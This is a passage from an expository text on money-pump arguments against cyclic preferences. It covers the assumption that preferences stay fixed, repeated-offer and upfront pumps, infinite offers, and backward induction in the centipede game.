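The agent must still reason at offer 2. Accepting B there leads to a further offer, so a disposition to choose B over C when nothing else is at stake does not settle the choice. The agent's disposition to choose C over A− becomes relevant only once it sees that accepting B leads to A−.

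The two views also differ on when a preference has changed. Thoma discusses Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer. A person wears a device that gives electric shocks. It has 1,000 settings, and the person receives $10,000 for each step up. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so the person always prefers the next one up, but the highest is so painful that they would give up all the money to return to the lowest. Suppose this person stops at setting 300. If preferences are judgements, the person may still prefer setting 301 and have acted against that preference. If preferences are dispositions to choose, stopping shows that the person no longer prefers 301.

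The second view makes constancy much harder to satisfy, because it counts refusing to act on a preference as a change of preference. An agent therefore cannot keep its cyclic preferences and escape a loss by refusing to act on one of them. On the first view, the agent can refuse without violating constancy, so a defender of the money pump has to explain why refusing would be irrational.

### Why the argument holds preferences fixed

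A money-pump argument is supposed to show that something is wrong with a pattern of preferences. The renter's loss cannot show this, because the renter's change of ranking explains it. Assuming that preferences stay fixed rules out this kind of explanation, just as assuming that the agent knows the offers in advance rules out ignorance. If an agent knows its ranking and correctly expects to keep it, but still pays for what it could have had for free, it is natural to suspect that the structure of the ranking is at fault.

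Dougherty argues that because the question is whether intransitive preferences are rationally permissible, it makes sense to consider agents who stably maintain them. Stability is part of the description of an imagined agent, so the argument doesn't have to claim that rational people never change their minds. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational if they force a violation in even one possible situation. The argument does need such an agent to be possible. The coffee drinker example suggests that this is so, since someone can easily go on wanting to cut down on sugar and liking sweet coffee through three offers.

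A defender could avoid the assumption by asking the agent to choose once from A, B and C, which leaves no time for preferences to change. Whichever it picks, it prefers another option. Thoma attributes a version of this argument to an earlier paper by Gustafsson, and it resembles the argument that Davidson and his colleagues gave before their story about Mr. S. But this argument requires the Maximization Rule. Thoma objects that the rule is plausible only for agents whose preferences already form an ordering, so it cannot be used to show that preferences should form one. The series of offers avoids that dispute by giving the agent two options at a time, but it requires the agent's preferences to stay fixed between offers.

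### The objection that agents may revise

Gustafsson reports that Paul Anand, Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick all objected in 1993 to the assumption that preferences stay fixed, arguing that agents must be allowed to revise them. A person who notices that their preferences are about to cost them money might sensibly change them. If a money-pump argument rules this out, the agent seems exploitable because it is not allowed to revise its preferences.

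Gustafsson agrees that revising one's preferences does not seem irrational, but he replies that the revision does not vindicate the preferences the agent started with. If the agent must give up its cyclic preferences to avoid becoming a money pump, the argument has succeeded. Hansson also suggests that the arrival of new options causes the change. Gustafsson answers that no new options arrive in these cases, because the agent knows the whole series from the start.

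The reply is convincing against someone who gives up the cycle for good, but less clearly so against someone who suspends it. Suppose the drinker loses their taste for three lumps whenever an exploiter is around and regains it when the exploiter leaves. They never pay, yet they have cyclic preferences nearly all the time. Thoma thinks that a person's desires often permit several rankings, as the renter's wishes for space, a view and a short commute do, and that switching between these rankings need not be irrational. She concludes that the money-pump argument works only for agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

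Gustafsson can answer that the drinker's own behaviour shows that an agent cannot have the cycle and be safe from exploitation at the same time. But to condemn the cycle on days when no exploiter is around, he needs Preferential Invulnerability, and someone who thinks that preferences may properly depend on the situation will resist that principle. Anyone who accepts it has no reason to judge a temporary revision less harshly than a permanent one, since in both cases the agent is safe only while it lacks the cycle.

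### The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, accepts that certain preferences lead an agent to a result it likes less than another it could have had. He denies that this makes those preferences irrational, and he argues for this by comparing the case to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given by Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, the police hold two bank robbers, Andy and Betty, in separate cells. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, and each wants to spend as little time in prison as possible.

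| | Betty stays silent | Betty informs |
|---|---|---|
| Andy stays silent | One year each | Andy ten years, Betty none |
| Andy informs | Andy none, Betty ten years | Seven years each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, Andy and Betty each serve less time by informing, whatever the other does. So both inform and serve seven years, when they could have served one. Few people conclude that Andy was irrational to want less time in prison. Hedden thinks we should treat an agent's time-slices, meaning the agent as it is at particular moments, in the same way. On his view, each makes the best choice it can, and a poor joint result doesn't show that any of them is irrational.

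One of his examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at twenty and knows he will be an equally fervent right-winger by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a contract that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather make neither gift than both, since they would cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the gift he can make then, whatever he does at the other age, so he makes both.

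Gustafsson replies that the comparison depends on the prisoners having different preferences. Andy most prefers to go free while Betty serves ten years, and Betty most prefers the reverse. If both wanted only to minimise their combined years in prison, each would do best to stay silent whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma. The nobleman's preferences at twenty and at sixty differ in a similar way. In a money pump, the agent has the same preferences throughout, so its time-slices should be able to avoid an outcome that they all like less. Unlike the prisoners, each also knows what the earlier ones chose, so coordination should not be a problem.

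This reply depends heavily on the assumption that preferences stay constant. If they changed, a money pump could be just another case like the nobleman's, in which successive selves have conflicting preferences. Constancy ensures that the time-slices agree about every pair of outcomes. If they also agreed on a fixed utility function, backward induction would lead them to the best available plan, as the proof for finite trees showed. So when time-slices that share a ranking, know the tree and choose rationally still end up paying for nothing, the problem seems to lie in that ranking.

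But Hedden has a further reason for his view, which applies even when the ranking is shared. He holds that rationality applies to the decisions an agent can make at a given moment, and that an agent can decide on a series of actions over time only if a decision at that moment would settle the whole series. On this view, if every decision in the series was rational when the agent made it, there is nothing left to criticise. In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden defends the general position that, for rational evaluation, your relation to your later self is no different in kind from your relation to another person. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* describes this position as the view that no fundamental requirement of rationality governs how an agent should be across time.

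The stability assumption is compatible with that view, since it describes an imagined agent and does not require anyone to keep their preferences. A ban on cyclic preferences is also compatible with the view, because an agent has all the preferences in a cycle at the same time. But the view conflicts with the Principle of Unexploitability, by which an agent is at fault for following one plan over several choices when it could have followed a better one. Hedden allows that cyclic preferences may be irrational on other grounds, since reasons cannot support every preference in a cycle if preferring A to B requires more reason to want A than B.

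Fullhart agrees with Hedden and generalises the point. He notes that most philosophers accept that following one's self-interest is self-defeating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet many treat self-defeat as decisive against theories that permit intransitive preferences. He argues that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism.

Gustafsson's argument does not require any single decision to be irrational, and he grants that an agent's first choice in a successful pump can be rational given its preferences. He objects that, because those preferences are cyclic, the agent cannot count on its later self to make the choices that would let it keep A for free.

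## Money pumps that exploit agents who reason backward

The coffee drinker escapes the standard pump by declining the second offer and keeping C, but only because the exploiter gives up after one refusal. In 1997, while thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel, Rabinowicz realised that a more persistent exploiter could take money from an agent with cyclic preferences, even one who knows every offer in advance and reasons backward from the last. Sobel's *Money Pumps* (2001) compares the two pumps, using an agent called George whose backward reasoning keeps him safe from the standard one.

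### A pump with repeated offers

The persistent exploiter can offer the same three trades: C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. But this exploiter always makes three offers, repeating any trade the agent has just declined. To keep A, the agent must decline the first trade three times.

The tree has seven choice nodes: one at the first offer, two at the second and four at the third. The table shows how to solve them, starting with the last offer and working back to the first. It uses Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's simplified version, in which only the trade for A− costs money.

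| Offer | Answers so far | Trade | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes, yes | A− for B | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |
| 3 | Yes, no | B for C | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| 3 | No, yes | B for C | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| 3 | No, no | C for A | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
| 2 | Yes | B for C | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |
| 2 | No | C for A | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
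| 1 | None | C for A | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |

The agent makes all three trades and pays for the cup it started with. At the second offer, an agent holding C can no longer keep it by declining B, because the exploiter would offer B again and the agent would take it. Declining therefore leads to B, while accepting leads to A−. The agent accepts because it prefers A− to B.

Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds. In his version, every trade costs a small amount ε. He assumes that this payment never reverses the agent's preference for the next option in the cycle, however many payments the agent has already made. The proof is by induction, starting from the last offer.

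The agent accepts the last offer because it prefers the next option even at a cost of ε and knows that no more offers will come.

Now suppose that at some earlier offer, with m offers still to come, the agent would accept all m of them whatever it does now. If it has already made j trades, declining leads to a total of j + m trades and accepting leads to j + m + 1. By assumption, the agent prefers to be one step further around the cycle, even at an extra cost of ε, so it accepts this offer too. By induction, it accepts every offer.

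With three options, ten full rounds and a charge of ten cents per trade, the agent makes thirty trades and ends up with its original option and $3 less. The exploiter must stop after a whole number of rounds, or the agent will finish with a different option from the one it started with. Whether the cycle is vicious or benign makes no difference, because each choice is between only two options.

The weak point is the agent's predictions about what would follow a refusal. A refusal is irrational by the standards of backward induction, so an agent who refuses may have reason to doubt that its later choices will be rational.

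### Paying at the start

Twenty years after the repeated-offers pump, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a simpler design, the Upfront Money Pump, which does not require the agent to trust its own rationality after an irrational choice. The agent again starts with A. The exploiter offers A−, then B, then C, each in exchange for A, and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Prediction |
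|---|---|---|---|
| 3: C for A | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
| 2: B for A | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| 1: A− for A | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |

The first offer is simply an invitation to hand over money. The drinker accepts it to avoid a choice they foresee making later. If they refused, they would take B at the second offer, although they like it less than A, because they would expect to end up with C if they kept A any longer.

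A myopic agent loses nothing in the Upfront pump. It declines A− and B because it prefers A to both, and then swaps A for C, which it prefers to A, without paying. A naive chooser who follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule is also safe, because that rule never permits choosing A− while A is available. The Upfront pump exploits the agent who reasons backward but not these two, the reverse of the standard pump.

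An agent with a fixed utility function can use backward induction to reach the best available plan in any finite tree, so the method causes such an agent no loss. An agent with cyclic preferences can also lose with either of the other methods. Both points count against a critic who blames the loss on backward induction rather than on the preferences.

The drinker's two predictions rely on the assumption that their preferences are fixed. They must expect to prefer C to A at the third offer. They must also expect that, at the second offer, they will prefer B to C and will still foresee taking C at the third. Only the preference for A− over B concerns their current choice.

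The money pump works only if the drinker makes both predictions. If they expected to have lost their sweet tooth by the third offer, they would predict keeping A at that offer, so they would decline B at the second offer and decline to pay at the first. If they expected to prefer C to B by the second offer, they would predict ending up with C, which they like better than A−, so again they would not pay.

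Unlike the standard pump, the Upfront pump need not assume that the agent's preferences stay the same when its holdings change, because the agent holds A at all three choices. But it relies more heavily on the stability assumption in another respect, because the agent pays immediately and never reaches either of the choices it predicted. Nothing that happens afterwards can confirm that its preferences would have lasted.

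### Longer cycles and larger losses

The same design works for longer cycles. Suppose an agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, but prefers Xₙ to X₁. It starts with X₁, and the exploiter plans to offer X₁−, then X₂, then X₃, up to Xₙ, stopping once the agent accepts. At the last offer, the agent would take Xₙ, which it prefers to X₁. At the offer before, it would take Xₙ₋₁, which it prefers to Xₙ. The same reasoning applies back to the first offer, where the agent is choosing between X₁− and X₂. It prefers X₁−, so it pays. For a cycle of a hundred options, the exploiter must plan a hundred offers but makes only the first, because the agent accepts it.

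Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to take more than a million dollars from an agent. The agent starts with A and can keep it for free by declining every offer. The exploiter first offers A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent declines, the exploiter offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99. The price falls by a cent after each refusal until the final offer, which is C for one cent.

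At the final offer, the agent would pay a cent to have C instead of A. At the offer before that, it would rather have B for two cents than C for one. At the offer before that, it would rather have A for three cents than B for two. The same reasoning applies at all 100,000,002 offers, so the agent pays the full price at the first offer.

This requires the extra assumption that, however much the options cost, the agent still prefers each option to the next one in the cycle when the preferred option costs one cent more. The assumption is easy to accept for small sums but less certain for someone close to ruin, whose views about sugar, or about a cent, may have changed. If it holds only up to a certain price, the exploiter can start near that price, so the possible loss depends on how high that price is.

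One objection, from 1974, is that money pumps need only cost their victims a negligible amount. Gustafsson replies that the exploitation signals irrationality, whatever the amount.

### The same design without a cycle

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use an upfront payment to exploit agents who care whether the odds are known, even if their preferences contain no cycle. Suppose there are two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the known urn are red. The agent knows nothing about the mix in the unknown urn. Someone will draw one ball from each. The agent prefers to bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black.

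Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls match in colour. If they match, the choice of urn makes no difference to a bet on red or to a bet on black. If they differ, a bet on red from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn wins, and the same holds with the colours swapped. An agent who still preferred the known urn for red would therefore have to prefer the unknown urn for black. So for at least one colour, the agent prefers the known urn now but will rank the unknown urn at least as high whatever it learns.

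Let X be the bet on that colour from the known urn, and Y the bet on it from the unknown urn. The agent holds X−, a slightly worse version of X. The exploiter offers to replace it with X−−, which is slightly worse again. If the agent declines, it will learn whether the balls match and can then swap X− for Y. It foresees that it would swap whatever it learns. It currently prefers X−− to Y, so it accepts X−−, although it could have kept X− for free.

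Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences over final outcomes stay fixed and that it knows how it will respond to each piece of news. The example shows that its preferences between bets can still change in foreseeable ways.

### Missing a gain

An agent with cyclic preferences can also do badly without anyone exploiting it. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes such a case. The agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A+, which is A with some extra money. It receives up to three offers: B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C. The offers stop as soon as it declines one.

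At the third offer, the agent would keep C, which it prefers to A+. Accepting C at the second offer would therefore leave it with C, so it would keep B, which it prefers to C. Accepting B at the first offer would then leave it with B, so it keeps A, which it prefers to B. It finishes with A, though it could have had A+ by accepting all three offers.

The agent has missed a sure gain, but it has not paid anyone and still has what it started with. The Upfront pump replaces the bonus at the end with a payment at the start, and the series of choices ends when the agent accepts an offer instead of when it declines one. Both pumps are BI-terminating problems, meaning that every move that backward induction prescribes ends the series. Rabinowicz had thought that no BI-terminating problem could exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, but the Upfront pump does.

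Gustafsson distinguishes missing a free gain from paying for nothing, though the two might seem equally irrational because in both cases the agent could have had the same thing with more money. His Principle of Unexploitability compares the agent's final outcome with what it would have had by walking away from every offer. In the 2001 problem the agent does walk away, so it does not violate the principle.

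### From paying to irrationality

In the Upfront pump, the agent knows the decision tree. It can decline every offer and keep A, or accept the first and get A−. It chooses A−, which violates Unexploitability, the principle that forbids knowingly paying for what one could keep for free. By Preferential Invulnerability, its preferences are therefore irrational in every situation.

A person can accept that rational agents avoid such losses without accepting that cyclic preferences are irrational. According to Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Chrisoula Andreou agrees in her book *Choosing Well* that rational agents do not foreseeably end up with results that are plainly bad by their own standards, but she still defends cyclic and other disorderly preferences as permissible.

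Elga and Gustafsson concede that many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability still need answers. They add that a defender of this inference should show that suitable preferences are not open to money pumps. Otherwise every agent might be exploitable, and exploitability would be no reason to give up cyclic preferences. For an agent with a fixed utility function in a finite tree, backward induction agrees with planning. Walking away is one of the plans available to this agent, so it never ends up with a plan that it ranks below walking away.

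### Can the agent secure what it started with?

Another objection is that the agent cannot keep A. It can decline to pay at the first offer, but it cannot make its later self decline B and C. The agent is therefore right to choose A− over the B it would otherwise get, and it seems unfair to accuse it of paying for something it could have had for free.

Gustafsson again replies that the cycle itself, not the tree, keeps the agent from securing A. An agent who prefers A to both B and C can face exactly the same offers and trust itself to decline them all.

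The reply explains the loss, but it leaves open in what sense the agent with the cycle "could" have kept A. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can intentionally follow it, forming the intention to continue at each choice. By that standard, the plan of declining three times is available, even though the agent can predict that it won't follow it. Hedden holds that an agent's options are only what it can settle by a present decision. Someone who agrees with him will reject Gustafsson's standard, and so will not accept that the agent violates Unexploitability.

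### Describing the outcomes more finely

The agent might also say that the full description of what it gets by paying is "A− when it could have kept A". It may like this less than B, even though it prefers A− to B in general. It would then decline the first offer, take B at the second, and pay nothing.

Gustafsson answers that if agents could distinguish outcomes however they liked, a ban on cyclic preferences would forbid nothing. Anyone whose choices seemed to reveal a cycle could say that A-instead-of-B is a different outcome from A-instead-of-C. He therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. A similar rule from the philosopher John Broome distinguishes outcomes exactly when rationality permits a preference between them. If two outcomes are so different that rationality requires a preferential gap between them, Broome's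 rule would treat them as the same, while Gustafsson's would not.

An example from Broome shows what the restriction does. A person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the only options are mountaineering and staying at home, they prefer mountaineering, because staying would then be cowardly. These preferences don't yet form a cycle, because staying at home as a coward differs from staying at home without being one.

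Now suppose the person also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. This completes a cycle, but nobody could build a money pump from it, because a choice between that outcome and mountaineering is impossible. Gustafsson replies that a person may reasonably care about the cowardice, not the list of alternatives. The relevant outcome is then staying at home without being a coward. A person can face a choice between that and mountaineering, for instance if they have a medical reason not to climb, so a money pump is possible again.

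To apply the rule to the Upfront pump, Gustafsson must show that a rational agent would not care, for its own sake, that it could have kept A. He argues that once an agent has lost the chance to keep A, that chance is a sunk cost and should not affect its choice. At the first offer the agent still has A, but Gustafsson says that it should already treat A as lost because it predicts that it will not keep it. This is less convincing than the ordinary advice to ignore sunk costs, since the agent's only reason for the prediction is the cycle whose rationality is in dispute.

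### Endless offers and faultless preferences

If money pumps can also exploit agents with rational preferences, then being exploitable does not show that an agent's preferences are irrational. Suppose an agent prefers more money to less and starts with A. An exploiter makes an endless series of offers to swap A for A+, then A+ for A++, and so on, adding money each time. The agent can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has. But if it accepts every offer, it must return all the added money and pay a little extra, which leaves it with A−.

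Each offer looks like an improvement, so it seems the agent should accept them all. But it would then have paid for something it could have kept for free. Barrett and Arntzenius describe a similar case in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, where an agent who takes the greatest available profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than one who always takes the least.

Defenders of money-pump arguments cannot dismiss these cases as far-fetched, because Preferential Invulnerability applies to every possible situation. If even one endless series forced an agent with faultless preferences to violate Unexploitability, the two principles would together imply that those preferences are irrational.

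Gustafsson replies that an agent who uses backward induction does not have to accept every offer. An endless series has no last offer from which to start, so he argues by contradiction. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, the agent would predict that it would accept all the later ones. Accepting would lead to A−, while declining would leave it with A. It prefers A, so accepting would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

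Rationality might still permit the agent to accept every offer without requiring it. To rule that out, Gustafsson adds the cautious principle that an agent should not choose one option over another if some rationally permitted continuation of the first leads to a result the agent likes less than every permitted result of the second. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to A−, whereas declining it leads only to A. The principle would therefore forbid accepting the first offer, so accepting every offer cannot be permitted.

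We cannot tell from these arguments when the agent should stop. Gustafsson shows that it should not always end the series at the first opportunity. He adds a first stage at which the agent can pay a small amount, slightly less than it would lose by accepting all the later offers, to make the exploiter go away. An agent who always stopped immediately would pay, and so would fall into another money pump.

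Gustafsson only sketches an answer. The agent should ignore any reason that it would no longer find compelling when the time came to act on it, then choose the best result that the remaining reasons support. It has a lasting reason not to pay for what it can keep, so it can end up with A. A plan to stop after some huge number of trades is arbitrary, and the agent would prefer to continue when it reached that number. It could instead randomize at each offer, with a small fixed probability of stopping. This would certainly end the series eventually, but only if the agent obeyed the result instead of randomizing again.

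Wherever the agent stops, it misses a sure gain, because one more trade would have brought more money. But an agent with faultless preferences can also miss a sure gain when it makes a single choice from infinitely many options, if there is always a better one. For this reason, Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, so he cannot use Rabinowicz's 2001 problem to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

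Gustafsson's proof also requires that declining an offer ends the series. In the puzzle of Satan's apple, Eve may eat any of infinitely many slices of an apple. Each slice is a small gain, but if she eats infinitely many, she suffers a penalty that outweighs them all. Refusing one slice does not end the offers. If Eve expects to eat all the later slices, she will suffer the penalty whether or not she eats this one, so she might as well eat it. Assuming that she should eat every slice therefore does not lead to the kind of contradiction Gustafsson uses.

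The puzzle comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In a Dutch book argument, people are judged irrational because they would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that such arguments have no force in infinite cases. On their view, a perfectly rational agent may face a sure loss that it could avoid only if it could bind itself in advance. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, examine several proposed solutions to such puzzles and conclude that, if these fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

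A defender could restrict the two principles to finite trees. This would not affect the Upfront pump, which has only three choices. But Preferential Invulnerability depends on Gustafsson's denial of rational luck, which has no exception for endless offers, so the defender would have to justify adding one.

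## Trust in one's own later rationality

An agent that knows its later preferences can predict its later choices only if it also expects to act on those preferences. Backward induction requires this expectation at every node in the tree, including nodes that the agent could reach only through an irrational choice. In the repeated-offers pump, the agent must expect to choose rationally even after irrationally declining an offer, which may be too strong an assumption.

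Game theorists raised this objection in the late 1980s about games with several players. Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, credits versions of it to Ken Binmore, Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden.

### The centipede game

The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, gives a three-move version in which Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. Each can go Out, which ends the game, or In, which continues it.

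| Moves | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes Out | $2 | $1 |
| Ann goes In, Bob goes Out | $1 | $4 |
| Ann goes In, Bob goes In, Ann goes Out | $4 | $3 |
| Everyone goes In | $3 | $6 |

Suppose each player cares only about their own money. At her second move, Ann would go Out, since $4 is more than $3. Bob foresees this, so he would go Out and take $4 instead of $3. Ann foresees that, so she goes Out at her first move and takes $2 instead of $1. Both would have had more if the game had reached her second move. Brandenburger notes that people in laboratory experiments do not play as backward induction predicts.

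Now suppose Ann goes In. Bob had planned to go Out because he expected Ann, being rational, to go Out at her next move. But if backward induction is correct, a rational Ann would not have gone In, so Bob has reason to wonder what she will do next. Let p be the probability he gives to her going In again. His expected payoff from going In is then 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p dollars, which is more than the $4 from going Out if p is greater than 1/3. If Ann thinks Bob would respond by going In, then going In is her rational move, because she can expect $4 from it and only $2 from going Out.

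The case for stopping at once requires Bob to keep trusting Ann's rationality after she makes a move that, by the same reasoning, a rational player would never make. Rabinowicz questions both the players' expectation that everyone will act rationally at every node and their expectation that everyone will keep this confidence whatever happens. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that a rational player stays on the prescribed path because of what would happen if they left it. Leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore.

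Other critics put the point in terms of common belief in rationality, meaning that everyone believes that everyone is rational, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Pettit and Sugden, whom Dougherty quotes, deny that either player can expect this common belief to survive every possible move. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny 1995) describes a game in which this belief cannot survive every course of play. Reny argues that departing from backward induction can then be perfectly rational, even if the players share the belief at the start.

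Bob can learn about Ann's later behaviour from her earlier behaviour only because she moves twice. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, studies a procedure for eliminating strategies that leaves only the backward-induction strategies if each player moves only once and there are no relevant ties. If someone moves more than once, other outcomes may survive too. In a money pump the same agent makes every move, so each of its choices could be evidence about the next.

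### Mistakes that stop the pump

Gustafsson shows how an agent with cyclic preferences could escape the repeated-offers pump in this way. The coffee drinker starts with A and knows that the exploiter will repeat any offer they decline. Suppose they make two predictions:

- After accepting the first offer, they would decline B twice and keep C.
- After declining the first offer, they would trade A for C and then C for B.

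The drinker prefers B to C, so they decline the first offer. They finish with B, which they like less than the A they started with, but they have paid nothing. Their preferences are the same as before and never change.

Under the first prediction, the drinker would make a mistake at the last offer by turning down B, which they prefer to C. Turning B down at the second offer would not be a further mistake, because accepting it there would lead to A−, and they prefer C to A−. But the drinker would make that mistake only after accepting the first offer, which is irrational given the two predictions. So they expect to choose irrationally only if they have already done so. A defender of the pump would have to claim that a rational agent must trust itself to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

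Rabinowicz considered this objection when he introduced the pump, and thought three offers were too few for it to matter. Dougherty quotes him as claiming that only the final choice requires an earlier violation of backward induction, and by then the agent has no later choices to predict. Dougherty points out that this is a slip, because an agent who declines the first offer has already violated backward induction and still has two choices to make.

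Rabinowicz could reply that an agent firmly committed to backward induction would dismiss a single lapse as an isolated mistake, but this reply does not cover agents whose commitment is weaker. Dougherty adds that the agent must predict, before the first offer, what it would do after declining twice. It may think that two isolated mistakes in a row would be too much of a coincidence, and that an agent who had made them would probably be disposed to make a third.

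### Problems in which every prescribed move is final

The centipede game, like the Upfront pump, is BI-terminating because backward induction always prescribes Out, which ends the game. The repeated-offers pump is not BI-terminating, because accepting the first offer leads to a second.

Another of Brandenburger's games shows why this matters. The order of moves is the same as in the centipede game, but Ann and Bob receive equal amounts: $2 each if Ann goes Out at once, $1 each if Bob goes Out, nothing if Ann goes Out at her second move, and $3 each if both always go In. Backward induction prescribes In at every move. But suppose that if Ann went In, Bob would expect her to go Out at her second move. He would then go Out to get $1 rather than nothing, so Ann, foreseeing this, goes Out at the start and gets $2. Brandenburger shows that this is compatible with rationality and common belief in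 rationality. Because Ann expects Bob to go Out, going In would be irrational for her, so Bob's belief that she is rational does not restrict what he may think of her if she goes In.

Robert Aumann first defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), where he proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information (one in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves). His theorem assumes that players would be rational even at nodes they know nobody will reach. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved an apparently opposite result. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces the disagreement to two ways of understanding what a player would do "if the node were reached".

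Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, avoids the dispute for that game by assuming only common knowledge, at the start, that players choose rationally at the nodes they actually reach. In the three-move version, if play reached Ann's second move, she would go Out, because $4 is more than $3. But then Bob must have gone In knowing that it would bring him $3, when he could have taken $4. That would be irrational, so play cannot reach Ann's second move. If play reached Bob's move, Ann must have gone In knowing that Bob would go Out and leave her $1, when she could have taken $2. That would also be irrational, so Ann goes Out at once. Each step rules out a node by finding an irrational choice just before it, so Aumann doesn't have to say how anyone would behave after an irrational choice.

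Rabinowicz's 1998 paper defends backward induction for BI-terminating games in general. He argues that players need only remain rational, and keep their trust in later rationality, at the nodes they can reach by rational moves. In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), Broome and Rabinowicz reconstruct the argument for the centipede from a common belief in rationality that holds at the start and lasts as long as nobody makes an irrational move. On these assumptions, Ann's going In can undermine Bob's trust in her only if the move is irrational.

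### The proof for the Upfront pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz adapt this reasoning to a single agent. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers A−, then B, then C in exchange, leaving once the agent accepts. Let us say that a node is rationally reachable if the agent can get there without making an irrational choice. The proof makes two assumptions about such nodes:

- At every rationally reachable node, the agent chooses rationally.
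- At every rationally reachable node, the agent trusts itself to choose rationally at the other rationally reachable nodes.

The agent also knows the tree and its preferences, which stay fixed. The proof has two steps.

Suppose the third offer is rationally reachable. The agent would accept C there, because it prefers C to A, and it would foresee this at the second offer. Declining B would therefore lead to C. The agent prefers B to C, so declining B would be irrational. But the agent can reach the third offer only by declining B, so the third offer is not rationally reachable, which contradicts the supposition.

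Now suppose the second offer is rationally reachable. Declining B there must be irrational, or else the third offer would be rationally reachable too. So the agent would accept B, and at the first offer it foresees that declining A− would lead to B. Since it prefers A− to B, declining A− would be irrational. But the agent can reach the second offer only by declining A−, which again contradicts the supposition. Declining the first offer is therefore irrational, and the agent must pay.

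Someone might object that accepting could also be irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that nothing prevents accepting from being rational. The agent may well expect to end up with B if it declines, and if it does expect this, it should clearly accept A−.

The proof rules out the kind of prediction that saves the drinker from repeated offers. Suppose the drinker expects that, after declining A−, they would mistakenly decline B and C as well and so keep A. Declining A− would then be rational, because they prefer A to A−. But this means the predicted mistakes would follow a rational choice, which the two assumptions forbid. The same is true if they expect to end up with C, which they also prefer to A−. The only definite expectation left is that they would end up with B, and this leads them to pay.

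The assumptions exclude an agent who expects to make mistakes even after choosing rationally. This exclusion is not a serious limitation, because a money-pump argument is about an agent who is rational in every respect except perhaps in its preferences.

### Why the proof fails for repeated offers

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also apply the proof to the repeated-offers pump. Suppose it is rational to decline the first offer. The drinker then still holds A, remains rational and trusts their later choices. At the second offer, accepting C cannot be irrational, because it guarantees at least C and may lead to B. If they accept C, they would take B at the last offer, but if they decline C a second time, they would get only C in the end. So they accept C and finish with B.

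To contradict the supposition, the proof would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A−, which the drinker prefers to B. It cannot show this, because if accepting the first offer is irrational, the assumptions leave open what the drinker would do afterwards. The drinker might keep C, which they like less than B, so declining the first offer can still be rational.

The weaker assumptions can suffice even when a problem is not BI-terminating. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mention a case from Brian Skyrms in which a bettor loses money by failing to update beliefs in the standard way. In this case, if we suppose that some alternative to the prescribed move is rational, we can show that the agent would prefer the prescribed move whatever followed it, so it doesn't matter whether the agent trusts its choices after that move.

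### Two pumps without backward induction

Dougherty tries to do without backward induction. In his Deluxe Money Pump, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz present it, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can trade a unit of A for a unit of C, then a unit of C for a unit of B, then a unit of B plus a small payment for a unit of A. Declining one trade does not stop the others. The table shows what the first trade does for each combination of later answers.

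| Later answers | If it accepts the first trade | If it declines the first trade |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | A, B, C, less the payment | A, A, B, less the payment |
| Accepts only the second trade | B, B, C | A, B, B |
| Accepts only the third trade | A, C, C, less the payment | A, A, C, less the payment |
| Declines both | B, C, C | A, B, C |

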